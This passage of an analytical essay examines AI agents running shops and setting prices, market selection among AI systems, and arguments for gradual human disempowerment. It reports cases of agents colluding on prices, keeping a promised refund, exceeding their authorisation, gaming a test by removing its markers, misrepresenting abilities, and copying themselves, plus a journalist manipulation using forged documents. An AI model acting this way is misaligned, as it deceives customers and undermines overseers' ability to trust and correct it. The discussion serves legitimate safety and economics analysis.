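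A common supplier could weaken competition even without sharing any data. Hadfield and Koh mention the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells many competitors AI agents that happen to be good at keeping prices high. Each buyer would see only that the product works well.

Part of the RealPage settlement concerns who sets the rent. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, landlords must be able to override a recommended rent, and the software may accept recommendations automatically only within limits the landlord has set, which must allow decreases as well as increases. This returns the decision to the landlord, but she can easily delegate it to the software again. If she allows changes of up to 3 percent a month, an asking rent of 1,500 dollars could reach almost 2,140 within a year without anyone reviewing it. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules"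 of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, thinks landlords can carry on mostly as before.

### Agents that run a shop

Pricing software takes over one decision, but in several trials developers have let AI agents make most of the decisions in a small business. The agents' results have been less impressive than one might expect from the pricing studies.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran Project Vend, in which a version of Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People set the goal of making a profit without running out of money and provided about $1,000. The agent decided what to stock and what to charge, looked for suppliers, and dealt with customers by chat. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves.

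The shop lost money. When a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about 15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. The agent bought metal cubes after somebody asked for one as a joke, then sold them at a loss. It gave Anthropic's employees a discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. At one point it also said it would put on a blazer and deliver orders in person.

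Customers intervened the most, and they mostly made things worse by asking for bargains. In a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records of its costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting. The shop then mostly stopped losing money. A second agent, assigned to act as chief executive, was too lenient to help much. The agents also supported a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until a member of staff mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

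Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested a similar shop in their newsroom that winter. They persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console. When the chief executive agent objected, they presented forged documents from the shop's supposed board of directors. The shop ended up more than 1,000 dollars in debt.

These failures complicate both views. The agent formed its own plans, as the structural view would expect, but the plans were poor and anyone with a convincing story could change them. In practice, its customers influenced the shop as much as its owner did. People got what they wanted, but this isn't what the tool view usually means by human control.

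In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from November 2025, 100 AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 sold on behalf of businesses. The researchers wrote the customers' requests, such as one for a restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating. The agents decided which businesses to contact, what to offer and whom to pay.

The better models did well when given a short list of suitable businesses. But the buying agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, so a fast reply could matter 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. If shops learned this, they would have more reason to invest in fast replies than in good food. Manipulation also led some models to send all their payments to a dishonest seller. The test deliberately left out human customers who could have intervened.

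A 2026 simulation by Andon Labs shows a different kind of failure, in which an agent took its assigned goal too far and nobody stopped it during the run. Agents competed in a simulated vending-machine market and could write to each other. Fish and colleagues note that the agents used these messages to collude. Their instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. A newer Claude model proposed common prices to its competitors, and it also promised a customer a refund and then kept the money.

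The office shop failed because the agent accommodated customers too readily, and the contest went wrong because the agent pursued only money. A human shopkeeper also has to balance pleasing customers against making money, but the owner has usually met her and has some idea how she will do it. An agent's balance can shift when the developer releases a new model, even if the owner's instructions stay the same.

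### How much firms delegate

Most firms now use AI, but we can't tell from this how many let it make decisions. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 88 percent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. Only 23 percent said it was expanding its use of AI agents anywhere, and no more than 10 percent said so for any single area, such as marketing or purchasing. The figures for agents have probably risen since.

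Even the lower figures may overstate delegation, because such a survey would count both agents that place orders themselves and agents that only prepare orders for a buyer to sign.

Pricing is more automated than most other decisions. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, in which over a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Much of that software probably followed simple rules, such as staying a cent below the cheapest competitor, in which case a person had chosen the pricing strategy. More recent evidence suggests a move towards software that learns. Fish and colleagues report that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. However, that share may have been tiny in 2010, and the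 airlines may still have analysts approve every fare.

To measure delegation properly, a survey would have to record what share of a system's proposals takes effect without anyone reviewing them, and how often people reject the ones they do review. RealPage, for example, could presumably count how often landlords override its recommendations.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had taken actions they were not authorised to take. These disclosures bear on the first premise of the tool argument, that AI systems have no goals of their own, but less directly than it may seem.

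An AI agent can overstep its instructions by treating a limit as one more obstacle to its assigned goal, much as a courier might run a red light to deliver a parcel on time. In that case, the agent has chosen the wrong means but is still pursuing the goal that people gave it.

To show that an agent had a goal of its own, researchers would need evidence that it pursued the same goal across unrelated assignments, including those where doing so made it worse at its job. A single unauthorised act isn't enough evidence, however much damage it causes.

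Like Amazon's recruitment program, these agents count against the second premise, that something without goals of its own can only serve people's goals. Their developers knew much more about them than a grocer knows about the program that sets her milk price, and had far more people monitoring them.

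## Market competition as selection among AI systems

Some writers describe competition as a form of selection, through which a trait can spread among AI systems without anyone planning it. Developers can correct an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a grocer can switch off a program that loses money. Thousands of separate decisions like these determine which AI systems stay in use, and most people making them think only about their own system.

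### Profit without foresight

The economic part of this argument is much older than today's AI. Alchian's 1950 article, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from a problem with the assumption that firms maximise profit. An owner who doesn't know the future can't simply pick the most profitable option, because each could turn out in many ways. One may promise a higher average profit than another but a greater risk of ruin. Alchian thought economists could explain a good deal without assuming that owners solve this problem. Firms that keep losing money eventually close, however good their owners' reasons were, and those that make money stay open, even if they were just lucky.

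He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though he knows nothing about the travellers and they know nothing about the petrol. If someone moves the stations to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, even though no traveller has changed her mind.

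Alchian made a weaker claim about competition than Friedman did three years later. He argued that a firm only has to do well enough to survive against its actual competitors, whose choices may all be far from the best. He also allowed that firms may copy a successful rival without knowing which of its habits made it successful.

Suppose 1,000 online shops use AI agents to answer customers, each with its own settings. In 50 of the shops, the agent happens to ask two extra questions before it grants a refund. Some customers give up, which saves each of these shops 300 euros a month. Every quarter, the 100 shops with the highest costs copy the settings of a shop with the lowest. After ten quarters, all 1,000 agents ask the extra questions. Imitation can spread the questions in this way even if no owner notices or wants them.

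Human staff could have spread the same habit, so the argument doesn't depend on AI. But a new clerk has to learn the habit, may get it wrong, and may tell the owner that customers hate it. A shop can copy an agent's settings exactly in a few seconds without anyone having to read them.

### From firms to AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends this reasoning to the AI systems themselves. He uses three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

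1. AI systems differ, because many developers build many of them.
2. Some of these differences affect how widely people use and copy a system.
3. New systems inherit features from the ones that did well.
4. So natural selection acts on AI systems.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits.
6. So the AI systems that spread will tend to be selfish.

"Selfish" here means furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, which the AI Safety Book explains requires no motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI managers that lay off thousands of workers, perhaps without believing that this is wrong. It also counts AI systems as selfish if they help people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret, because this reduces people's control.

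Hendrycks's argument therefore doesn't require AI systems to have goals of their own, so the first premise of the tool argument, that they have none, does not rebut it. A trait can spread whether or not the system that has it wants anything. But this also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds, because the program that replaced the shop manager counts as selfish if it spread at her expense, even though the owner is pleased with it and can still switch it off.

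Hendrycks's conclusion that humanity could lose control of its future depends on AI systems that deceive people and gain power over them. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to produce such systems. In nature, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or between animals that can do each other favours, and he doubts that either condition will protect people from AI systems much more capable than they are. This doubt is reasonable for a system that no longer needs anything from people, but an agent that survives only because customers keep paying for it has to be useful to them, or at least seem useful.

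### Selection for growth

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that if firms became largely automated, competition would select for growth. Economists from several schools think that firms tend to maximise their growth. This may be because managers want bigger firms, but there is also an evolutionary explanation: the firms that grow fastest come to make up most of the economy, whatever their managers want.

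A firm's growth depends heavily on its retained earnings, the profits that it keeps. Pueyo writes the total for all firms as an equation, which in simplified notation is

*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

*F* is the value of what firms produce, *wL* is wages, *iK* is what firms pay to households that own or lend capital, *δK* is the wear on machines and buildings, and *g* is net taxes. A firm that avoids a payment without producing less has more left for expansion, so selection favors firms that pay less in wages, dividends and taxes.

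Suppose two automated firms start with equal capital and each earns 10 percent a year on it. One pays half of its earnings to its shareholders and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent. After 20 years, the firm that pays its shareholders has 28 percent of the two firms' combined capital, and after 50 years it has 9 percent.

Pueyo follows this process to an economy in which firms with no effective owners have outgrown the rest, and AI has replaced senior managers as well as workers. Firms would buy mainly from one another to expand, and he concludes that their production would serve no purpose. He assumes that programmers have already learned how to give AI systems the goals they intend, so the pursuit of growth would come from competition among firms rather than from a programming mistake.

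This thought experiment about superintelligence removes nearly all political limits on markets and nearly all technical limits on production. It also oversimplifies dividends. Investors fund a new firm because they expect a return, so a firm that promised never to pay them would have trouble starting. Selection for retained earnings alone wouldn't get rid of the owners, since many fast-growing companies pay no dividends today but still have shareholders who can sell their shares or vote out the board.

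### Twenty agents in a market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether competition can change AI agents that are unaware of it. They put 20 agents in a simulated market for arithmetic. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

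Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but was charged 1 unit for every token it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. Its replacement received an altered copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random. The same language model altered the prompt, with instructions to rewrite it "with variation". The agents had no information about the payment rules or their own performance, and no memory of earlier rounds.

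The average agent lost about the same amount in both markets at the start. Where tokens cost money, it earned 100 in the first round and used 309 tokens at a price of 1 each, a loss of 209. At that rate, an agent with a starting balance of 1,000 would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Where errors cost money, the average agent answered 37 percent of the questions correctly. It earned 100 and paid an average of 315 in fines, a loss of 215. To avoid losing money, an agent had to use no more than 100 tokens in the first market or answer at least 80 percent of the questions correctly in the second.

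The table shows the averages over ten runs of each version.

| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The version without selection had no money or bankruptcy. Each round, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents, to test what rewriting does by itself. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. The rise was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to matter for the other results. The language model may tend to write more elaborate prompts each time, which would improve accuracy without any competition.

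Some of the rise to 94 percent may therefore have been unrelated to the fines. The difference between 94 and 67 percent is statistically significant, though not by much. The fall to 10 percent is more convincing evidence of selection, because if rewriting tends to raise accuracy, selection had to outweigh that tendency.

Accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market put no price on accuracy. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82. One of the successful prompts began, "You are a silent calculator." In eight of the ten runs, all the agents in the last round descended from a single one of the original 20, which never happened without selection. The agents were still not well adapted, since an agent that uses 160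 tokens loses 60 units a round and goes bankrupt in 17 rounds.

No agent or person planned to sell fast, wrong answers. The language model wrote the prompts, and the payment rule determined which ones spread. But the experimenters wrote that rule and chose to have it ignore errors. A real customer who found that nine answers in ten were wrong would stop buying. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents that do poor work are less likely to succeed where customers check it, but point out that in some fields nobody can check it, or nobody does.

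They also say the market was unrealistic, since the agents didn't set prices or trade with each other. The agents all used one model, and another might evolve differently. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of the agents survived each round of a game about giving. Cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those that used GPT-4o. These agents knew the rules of the game, so some of the change may have come from planning.

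Another experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues cite gives some support to Hendrycks's prediction of deception. Ying and others had AI agents bid for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent revised its own behaviour, so the deception could spread without bankruptcies.

### Learning towards the wrong target

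*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, compares selection with faster ways of adapting. Their model is abstract but fits a simple business.

Suppose copies of an AI agent each manage a kiosk. Before every summer, each copy chooses to stock either ice cream or soup. In a warm summer, each ice-cream kiosk earns enough to open a second one, and the soup kiosks close. In a cold summer, the reverse happens. If every copy chose ice cream, the first cold summer would close every kiosk. The number of kiosks grows fastest in the long run if the fraction of copies that stock ice cream equals the probability of a warm summer. If 80 percent of summers are warm, 80 percent of the copies should stock ice cream.

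Lo and Zhao call the growth lost through any other choice the *growth regret*:

*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one set of probabilities describes events that really follow another. In the example, the real probabilities are those of warm and cold summers, and the copies' choices serve as the description. Regret is zero only if the choices match the real probabilities. Near the best choice, doubling the error makes the regret about four times as large.

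If 80 percent of summers are warm but only half of the copies stock ice cream, the regret is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.193. With an even split, half of the kiosks double and half close every summer, so the total stays the same. With the best split, it grows by about 21 percent a year in the long run.

Lo and Zhao then change the probabilities and compare three ways of adapting. In *Darwinian* adaptation, copies never change their behaviour, but those that already suit the new conditions slowly come to outnumber the others. In *Lamarckian* adaptation, copies also learn, and their successors inherit what they have learned. In *agent-directed* adaptation, the agent also decides how many variants of its own behaviour to try, and an evaluator picks the best one to learn from, somewhat as AlphaEvolve keeps its highest-scoring programs.

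In the main simulation, the probability of one state rises from 40 to 60 percent, and at first only one individual in 10,000 suits the new conditions. Darwinian adaptation takes about 145 generations to remove 99 percent of the regret. Lamarckian adaptation takes 22 if learning closes a tenth of the gap each generation. Agent-directed adaptation takes about six with one variant per generation, and four with ten.

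All this assumes that the evaluator knows what the best behaviour is. Lo and Zhao also prove a theorem about an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose 80 percent of summers are warm, but the evaluator prefers variants closer to an even split. By the evaluator's measure, the copies improve as fast as before, and trying more variants speeds this up. But they are approaching an even split, so their true regret settles near 0.193 however many variants are tried.

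Something similar has happened in a real system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code. According to Lo and Zhao, one agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

In the model, competition can correct the evaluator's mistake. If some kiosks already use the 80 percent split and keep to it, they outgrow the others, and in the long run the kiosks' total regret halves about every two generations. If the evaluator's target is only slightly wrong, at 75 percent, the regret is smaller at any one time but takes about 50 generations to halve.

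This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the arithmetic market, where competition made the answers worse because an agent could survive by satisfying a rule that ignored whether its answers were right. A kiosk survives by suiting the actual weather. The correction also depends on some kiosks having ignored the mistaken evaluator. If every company tunes its agents to the same flawed test, competition may have no better agent to favour.

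### Selection inside firms

A firm also selects among its own AI agents when its managers keep some, copy others and switch off the rest. Their choices can work against what happens in the market. *From Firms to Computation* describes this with the *Price equation*, which biologists use to separate selection between groups from selection within them. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*w̄* Δ*π̄* = Cov(*w*, *π*) between firms + average Cov(*w*, *π*) within firms

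Here *π* is the trait of interest, *w* is the number of successors per initial agent or firm, and a bar means an average. Cov, the *covariance*, is positive if agents or firms with more of the trait tend to have more successors.

A trait can become more common among AI agents overall even as it becomes rarer within every firm. Suppose two firms use 100 AI agents each. In the first firm 80 agents report their own mistakes, and in the second only 20 do. Managers in both firms mostly copy the agents with the cleanest records, so the share that reports mistakes falls from 80 to 75 percent in the first firm and from 20 to 16 percent in the second. But customers discover the second firm's mistakes, and it shrinks to 50 agents while the first grows to 160. Across both firms, 128 of the 210 agents now report their mistakes, or 61 percent, up from 50 percent.

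In the equation, selection between the firms contributes 0.165 and selection within them contributes −0.05. Dividing their sum, 0.115, by the average growth factor of 1.05 gives the increase of 11 percentage points.

The result depends on how often customers discover mistakes. If they seldom do, the firms might end up with 104 and 100 agents. Only 94 of those 204 agents, or 46 percent, would then report their mistakes, which would mean that selection inside the firms had a larger effect than competition between them.

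*From Firms to Computation* adds separate terms for selection among people and among AI agents, and for the links between them. For instance, a manager might get promoted because her agents' records look clean, and then have more agents to choose from. As the paper notes, the equation makes no assumptions about causes. It can divide a measured change into these terms, but it can't predict which kind of selection will be stronger.

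### Breeding and free evolution

Even if selection acts on AI systems, it may not be the kind that produces selfish animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich say that Lewontin's three conditions are only a minimum, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, organisms inherit traits from a few parents, and small changes build up over many generations. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, redesign large parts of a system at once, and have some idea of what a change will do. The process becomes less like evolution in the wild as this foresight directs more of it.

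Some writers compare AI to domesticated animals. People decide which dogs breed, and they have mostly chosen friendly and obedient ones. If developers and customers also want helpful, obedient AI systems, even intense competition between companies needn't produce aggressive ones.

Boudry and Friederich also draw on the history of aviation and nuclear energy. Aircraft makers compete hard, yet competition hasn't led them to build planes that crash often. One reason is that crashes are widely reported, and the maker loses orders. The comparison is less reassuring for faults that customers don't hear about.

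Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's warning. They think superintelligent AI systems could put human societies in grave danger if the systems went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Müller and colleagues are more worried than Boudry and Friederich about a move from the first to the second. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend absolute and centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry, in the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees that evolution deserves more attention in debates about AI risk, but thinks the dangerous scenario is further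 away than they suggest.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong. Breeders judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. A system that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses would probably pass 1,000 tests, but it would fail about 100 times a day if used a million times a day.

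They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability didn't result from evolution, but think it could allow evolution to begin. For that to happen, the systems would have to keep copying themselves and finding computers to run on, and the copies would have to differ in ways that later copies inherit.

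Müller and colleagues argue that governments should act before the evidence is conclusive, since the worst outcome might be the collapse of society. They also say that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but this adds little support because their argument about breeding already draws on his. Their case for acting early is stronger, although it leaves open how much convenience or growth a government should give up.

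Dog breeding offers some support to both sides. Bulldog breeders had complete control over reproduction, yet selecting for flat faces also left many bulldogs struggling to breathe, which the breeders did not intend. Similarly, the arithmetic market's charge for tokens led to wrong answers. But breeding for flat faces did not make bulldogs more like wolves. Such side effects are a reason to expect unwanted traits in AI systems, and only a weak reason to expect power-seeking.

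People can also influence evolution without breeding anything. Boudry's essay mentions antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which are common because people have tried so hard to kill bacteria. A developer could make a similar mistake by withdrawing every agent it catches misbehaving. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants misbehave, and monitoring can detect 90 of these. After the developer removes those 90, only 10 of the remaining 910 misbehave, but monitoring can't detect them, and any agents copied from them may misbehave in the same undetected way.

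Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The arithmetic market shows the difficulty. The experimenters set the payments and controlled every replacement, which makes them breeders, but they didn't choose the prompts that spread or the low accuracy that came with them.

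### When the buyers are the breeders

Most companies that use AI agents didn't develop them, but their choices about which agents to buy, keep and copy affect which ones survive. A company mainly sees how an agent affects the company's own results, whereas a dog breeder can look at a whole litter.

In the example of the online shops, each owner saves 300 euros a month when her agent asks more questions before granting a refund. Suppose each shop's customers together spend an extra 50 hours a month answering these questions. If an hour of their time is worth 15 euros, they lose time worth 750 euros, which doesn't appear in any shop's accounts. An owner who works this out can do little about it, because she would give up 300 euros a month by restoring the old settings, and the other 999 agents would still ask the extra questions.

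As with the shops that dropped the small dairy, each owner may have got what she wanted from her tool, but none of them chose the overall result. Which agents spread depended on what the owners could measure and had to pay for.

An AI developer may see more than any single shop does. If all the shops rent their agents from one developer, it could compare refund times across them and change the settings for everyone. A few large developers could therefore have more control over selection than dog breeders had. But they compete for the shops' business, so they have reason to favor agents that lower the shops' costs.

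Whoever decides what agents get paid for also has a lot of influence. In the arithmetic experiment, the same starting prompt produced careful agents under one payment rule and quick agents under another. The careful agents used 443 tokens and got 6 percent of the answers wrong, while the quick ones used 160 tokens and got 90 percent wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that charges for both tokens and errors. By a rough calculation, at 1 unit per token, the careful agents become cheaper once the fine for each error exceeds about 337 units. If customers notice only one error in ten, the fine has to exceed about 3,370 units.

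A legislature could raise the cost of errors by making providers liable for them, and customers could do so by checking more answers. Both would change the conditions of selection, which Snower includes in reflexive evolution. Pueyo wants to go much further and make a firm's sales depend on how much it pays in wages and how few natural resources it uses. One instrument he considers is the "common good balance sheet", a set of social and environmental indicators that customers and governments would use to choose between firms.

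The balance sheet would itself be an evaluation target of the kind that Lo and Zhao analyse, so the firms that did best would be those that suited its indicators. If the balance sheet counted hours of staff training but not what staff learned, a firm could improve its position by putting all its staff through the cheapest course available.

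## Human work, spending and ownership as sources of control

Competition selects for whatever somebody will pay for. So far that has mostly been what people want, because people do most of the work and, in the end, most of the buying. A cashier at the grocery chain can influence the economy by working, spending money, owning a few assets through her pension fund, and voting. Each of these gives her little influence, but the influence of millions of people like her adds up.

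### Four levers

A retail chain needs its cashiers' *labour*. If they strike for a day, it loses that day's sales, say 400,000 euros. Even if they never strike, the chain has to offer hours and pay that they will accept. If self-service tills come to handle 90 percent of sales, a strike costs only 40,000 euros. The cashiers have then lost most of their bargaining power, even if nobody has cut their pay.

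Her *spending* influences what the chain stocks. When she and her neighbours buy more goat's cheese, somebody makes more of it. People sometimes use this influence deliberately, for example in a boycott, but most of it comes from ordinary shopping. It is proportional to income, and most people's income comes from work, so losing her wages would weaken this influence too. So would letting an AI agent do her shopping and no longer looking at what it chose.

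*Ownership* lets people appoint a company's directors, decide what it invests in, or sell it. The cashier owns a tiny part of several hundred companies through her pension fund, which has never asked her opinion. Ownership gives people less control when it is spread this thinly or when the owners can't follow what their company is doing.

Her *vote* counts as much as the chain owner's, and it can change the rules for everything else, such as the minimum wage. But governments have also paid attention to citizens because they need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems did this work and produced most of the tax revenue, a government would risk less by ignoring the cashier's vote.

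### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose all these levers without any AI system trying to take them away. They call an economy, a culture or a state *aligned* to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees this.
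2. People keep them aligned in two ways: explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI makes the systems less dependent on people, both kinds of influence get weaker.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can spread to the rest.
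6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

Firms have several reasons to start this process. A firm that gives its AI systems more authority may make decisions faster than its competitors, and copying an AI system is much cheaper than training a person. A student who expects AI to do the accounts in ten years won't train as an accountant, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to automate accounting.

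Implicit influence is the most original part of the argument, but being needed protects people only if they are also free to refuse. Slaveholders depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people and gave them almost nothing in return. This qualification narrows the second premise but leaves the third mostly intact, since a worker whom nobody needs can't achieve much by refusing.

The fifth premise is a reason to doubt that one system will correct another. Governments regulate markets, for example, but companies also lobby governments, and the tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence both policy and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the links between the systems can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful. The tobacco example shows that checks and balances can fail, though governments did eventually restrict smoking.

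### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people consume 60. Thirty years later it produces 1,000, of which people consume 120. They are twice as rich, but their share of demand has fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent. Output has grown by about 8 percent a year and human consumption by 2.3 percent. People in most rich countries would consider 2.3 percent quite a good rate, so they might not notice that anything was wrong.

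Households' smaller share of spending matters when people compete for something that nobody can make more of. Otherwise it isn't obviously a problem, because a household market that has doubled in size will still pay for better stoves and better cheese. Suppose there is one river valley, which people want as a park and AI companies want for cooling data centres. If each side offers 1 percent of its annual spending, people at first outbid the companies by 0.6 to 0.4. Thirty years later, people's offer has doubled to 1.2, but the companies offer 8.8.

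Relative loss can become absolute loss in the same way. Suppose people used to spend 30 of their 60 units on food, housing and heating, and now have 120 to spend. If competition for land and energy has made these necessities five times as expensive, the original quantities cost 150, and people can't afford them even if entertainment is almost free. Kulveit and colleagues also mention that markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need.

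In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what must be true for people to lose power because AI gains it. The example suggests that one such condition is scarcity. If land and energy were unlimited, the other 880 units could do people little harm, at least as long as nobody used them to buy political influence.

Human consumption is also an imperfect measure of human influence. Chinese households have for years consumed only about 40 percent of the country's output, partly because China invests so much. If the 880 units are paying for power stations that will heat people's homes later, people's share has only been delayed. Whether they eventually receive it depends on whether anyone can decide that there are enough power stations.

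### Whether firms need paying customers

A single firm has little reason to keep people prosperous, although firms as a group may have one, since they can't sell anything to people who have no money. If the grocery chain saves 1 million euros in wages, and its former staff used to spend 5 percent of that in its shops, it loses 50,000 euros of sales. Landlords, cinemas and other shops bear most of the loss.

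Firms can also sell to each other. Kulveit and colleagues cite Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's idea of a "production web", in which automated companies prefer to deal with each other because it is faster. A mine might sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a data centre, which sells planning services to the mine. None of these companies would lose revenue if people became poor.

Such a web could in principle grow without human customers, much as in Pueyo's thought experiment about firms without effective owners. But if people own the mine and the factory, they can take some of the profits and spend them on themselves. The objection about customers therefore depends on whether the firms have owners who can do this.

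### Whether owners can stay in charge

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) explain why ownership would matter much more. In the past, workers and machines have made each other more productive. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, so when rich people accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less, and wages rose. If robots can also do the hammering, additional capital stays useful, and the share of income that goes to its owners approaches 100 percent.

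Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition for this outcome, so full automation doesn't guarantee it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly finds that workers' income can survive as automation nears completion. For example, if people's share of tasks falls from 50 to 5 percent but pay for each remaining task rises twentyfold, total wages double.

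Even if all income went to owners, the owners would still be people who could direct the machines, so the tool view would hold even in an economy where nobody worked. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, replies that landed aristocrats were in much the same position at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital, controlled politics and could have financed the factories, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force.

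He gives several reasons. The most profitable capital was now in factories and railways, which landowners didn't understand well. They couldn't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that started small and reinvested their own profits. Managers, founders and others with better information also took some of the gains. Owners of today's companies could lose ground in the same ways to owners of new kinds of assets.

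One reader of the essay pointed out that heirs of the European nobility are still rich on average, and another replied that only a small fraction of the old landowning class had kept its position. The comparison is also imperfect because the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people. To displace human owners, AI systems would have to acquire assets themselves or make the important decisions while people remained the legal owners. Another commenter thought that reliably aligned AI would prevent this, just as an aristocrat whose managers and workers were all devoted to enriching him would probably have kept his share.

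Even if managers were devoted to the owners, the owners might not understand enough to direct them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for close supervision, and economic decisions may become too complex for people to make sensibly. An owner might have the right to stop any of 10,000 projects but not know which ones to stop. She would then have little real control, like a manager who has 45 seconds to review each proposal.

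Nominal ownership can still pay well. Most people with an index fund couldn't name half the companies in it, yet they receive dividends because the law protects investors even if they don't understand the business. So owners might lose their influence over what the economy produces but keep their income. That would be a fairly comfortable form of relative disempowerment, and it would last only as long as courts and governments enforced the owners' claims.

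### Whether states can tax and regulate

People who own nothing would depend even more on the state. In the economy that produces 1,000 units, a government could restore people's original 60 percent share by taxing the other 880 units at about 55 percent and handing out the money, as long as output didn't fall. Bond and Kremens favour a tax-funded basic income to remedy the harm done when all income goes to owners. Trammell and Patel argue that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital or its income could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

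Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. A government that collects taxes from workers needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it instead gets its revenue from AI companies and hands out money to everyone else, people depend on a government that has much less need of them. They cite as a precedent the *rentier state*, which lives on oil or other natural resources and can often afford to ignore its citizens.

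Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But most Norwegians of working age have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway's experience doesn't show how a state would treat people it didn't need.

Pensioners are a better test of whether people can keep influence without working. In the United States, poverty among old people fell from 30 to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research that attributes the entire fall to more generous public pensions, and he considers abolishing them politically impossible. Retired people's votes have been enough to protect them, but most also have children and friends who still work, and everyone else expects to be old one day. If the economy needed almost nobody's labour, people without work would lack some of this support.

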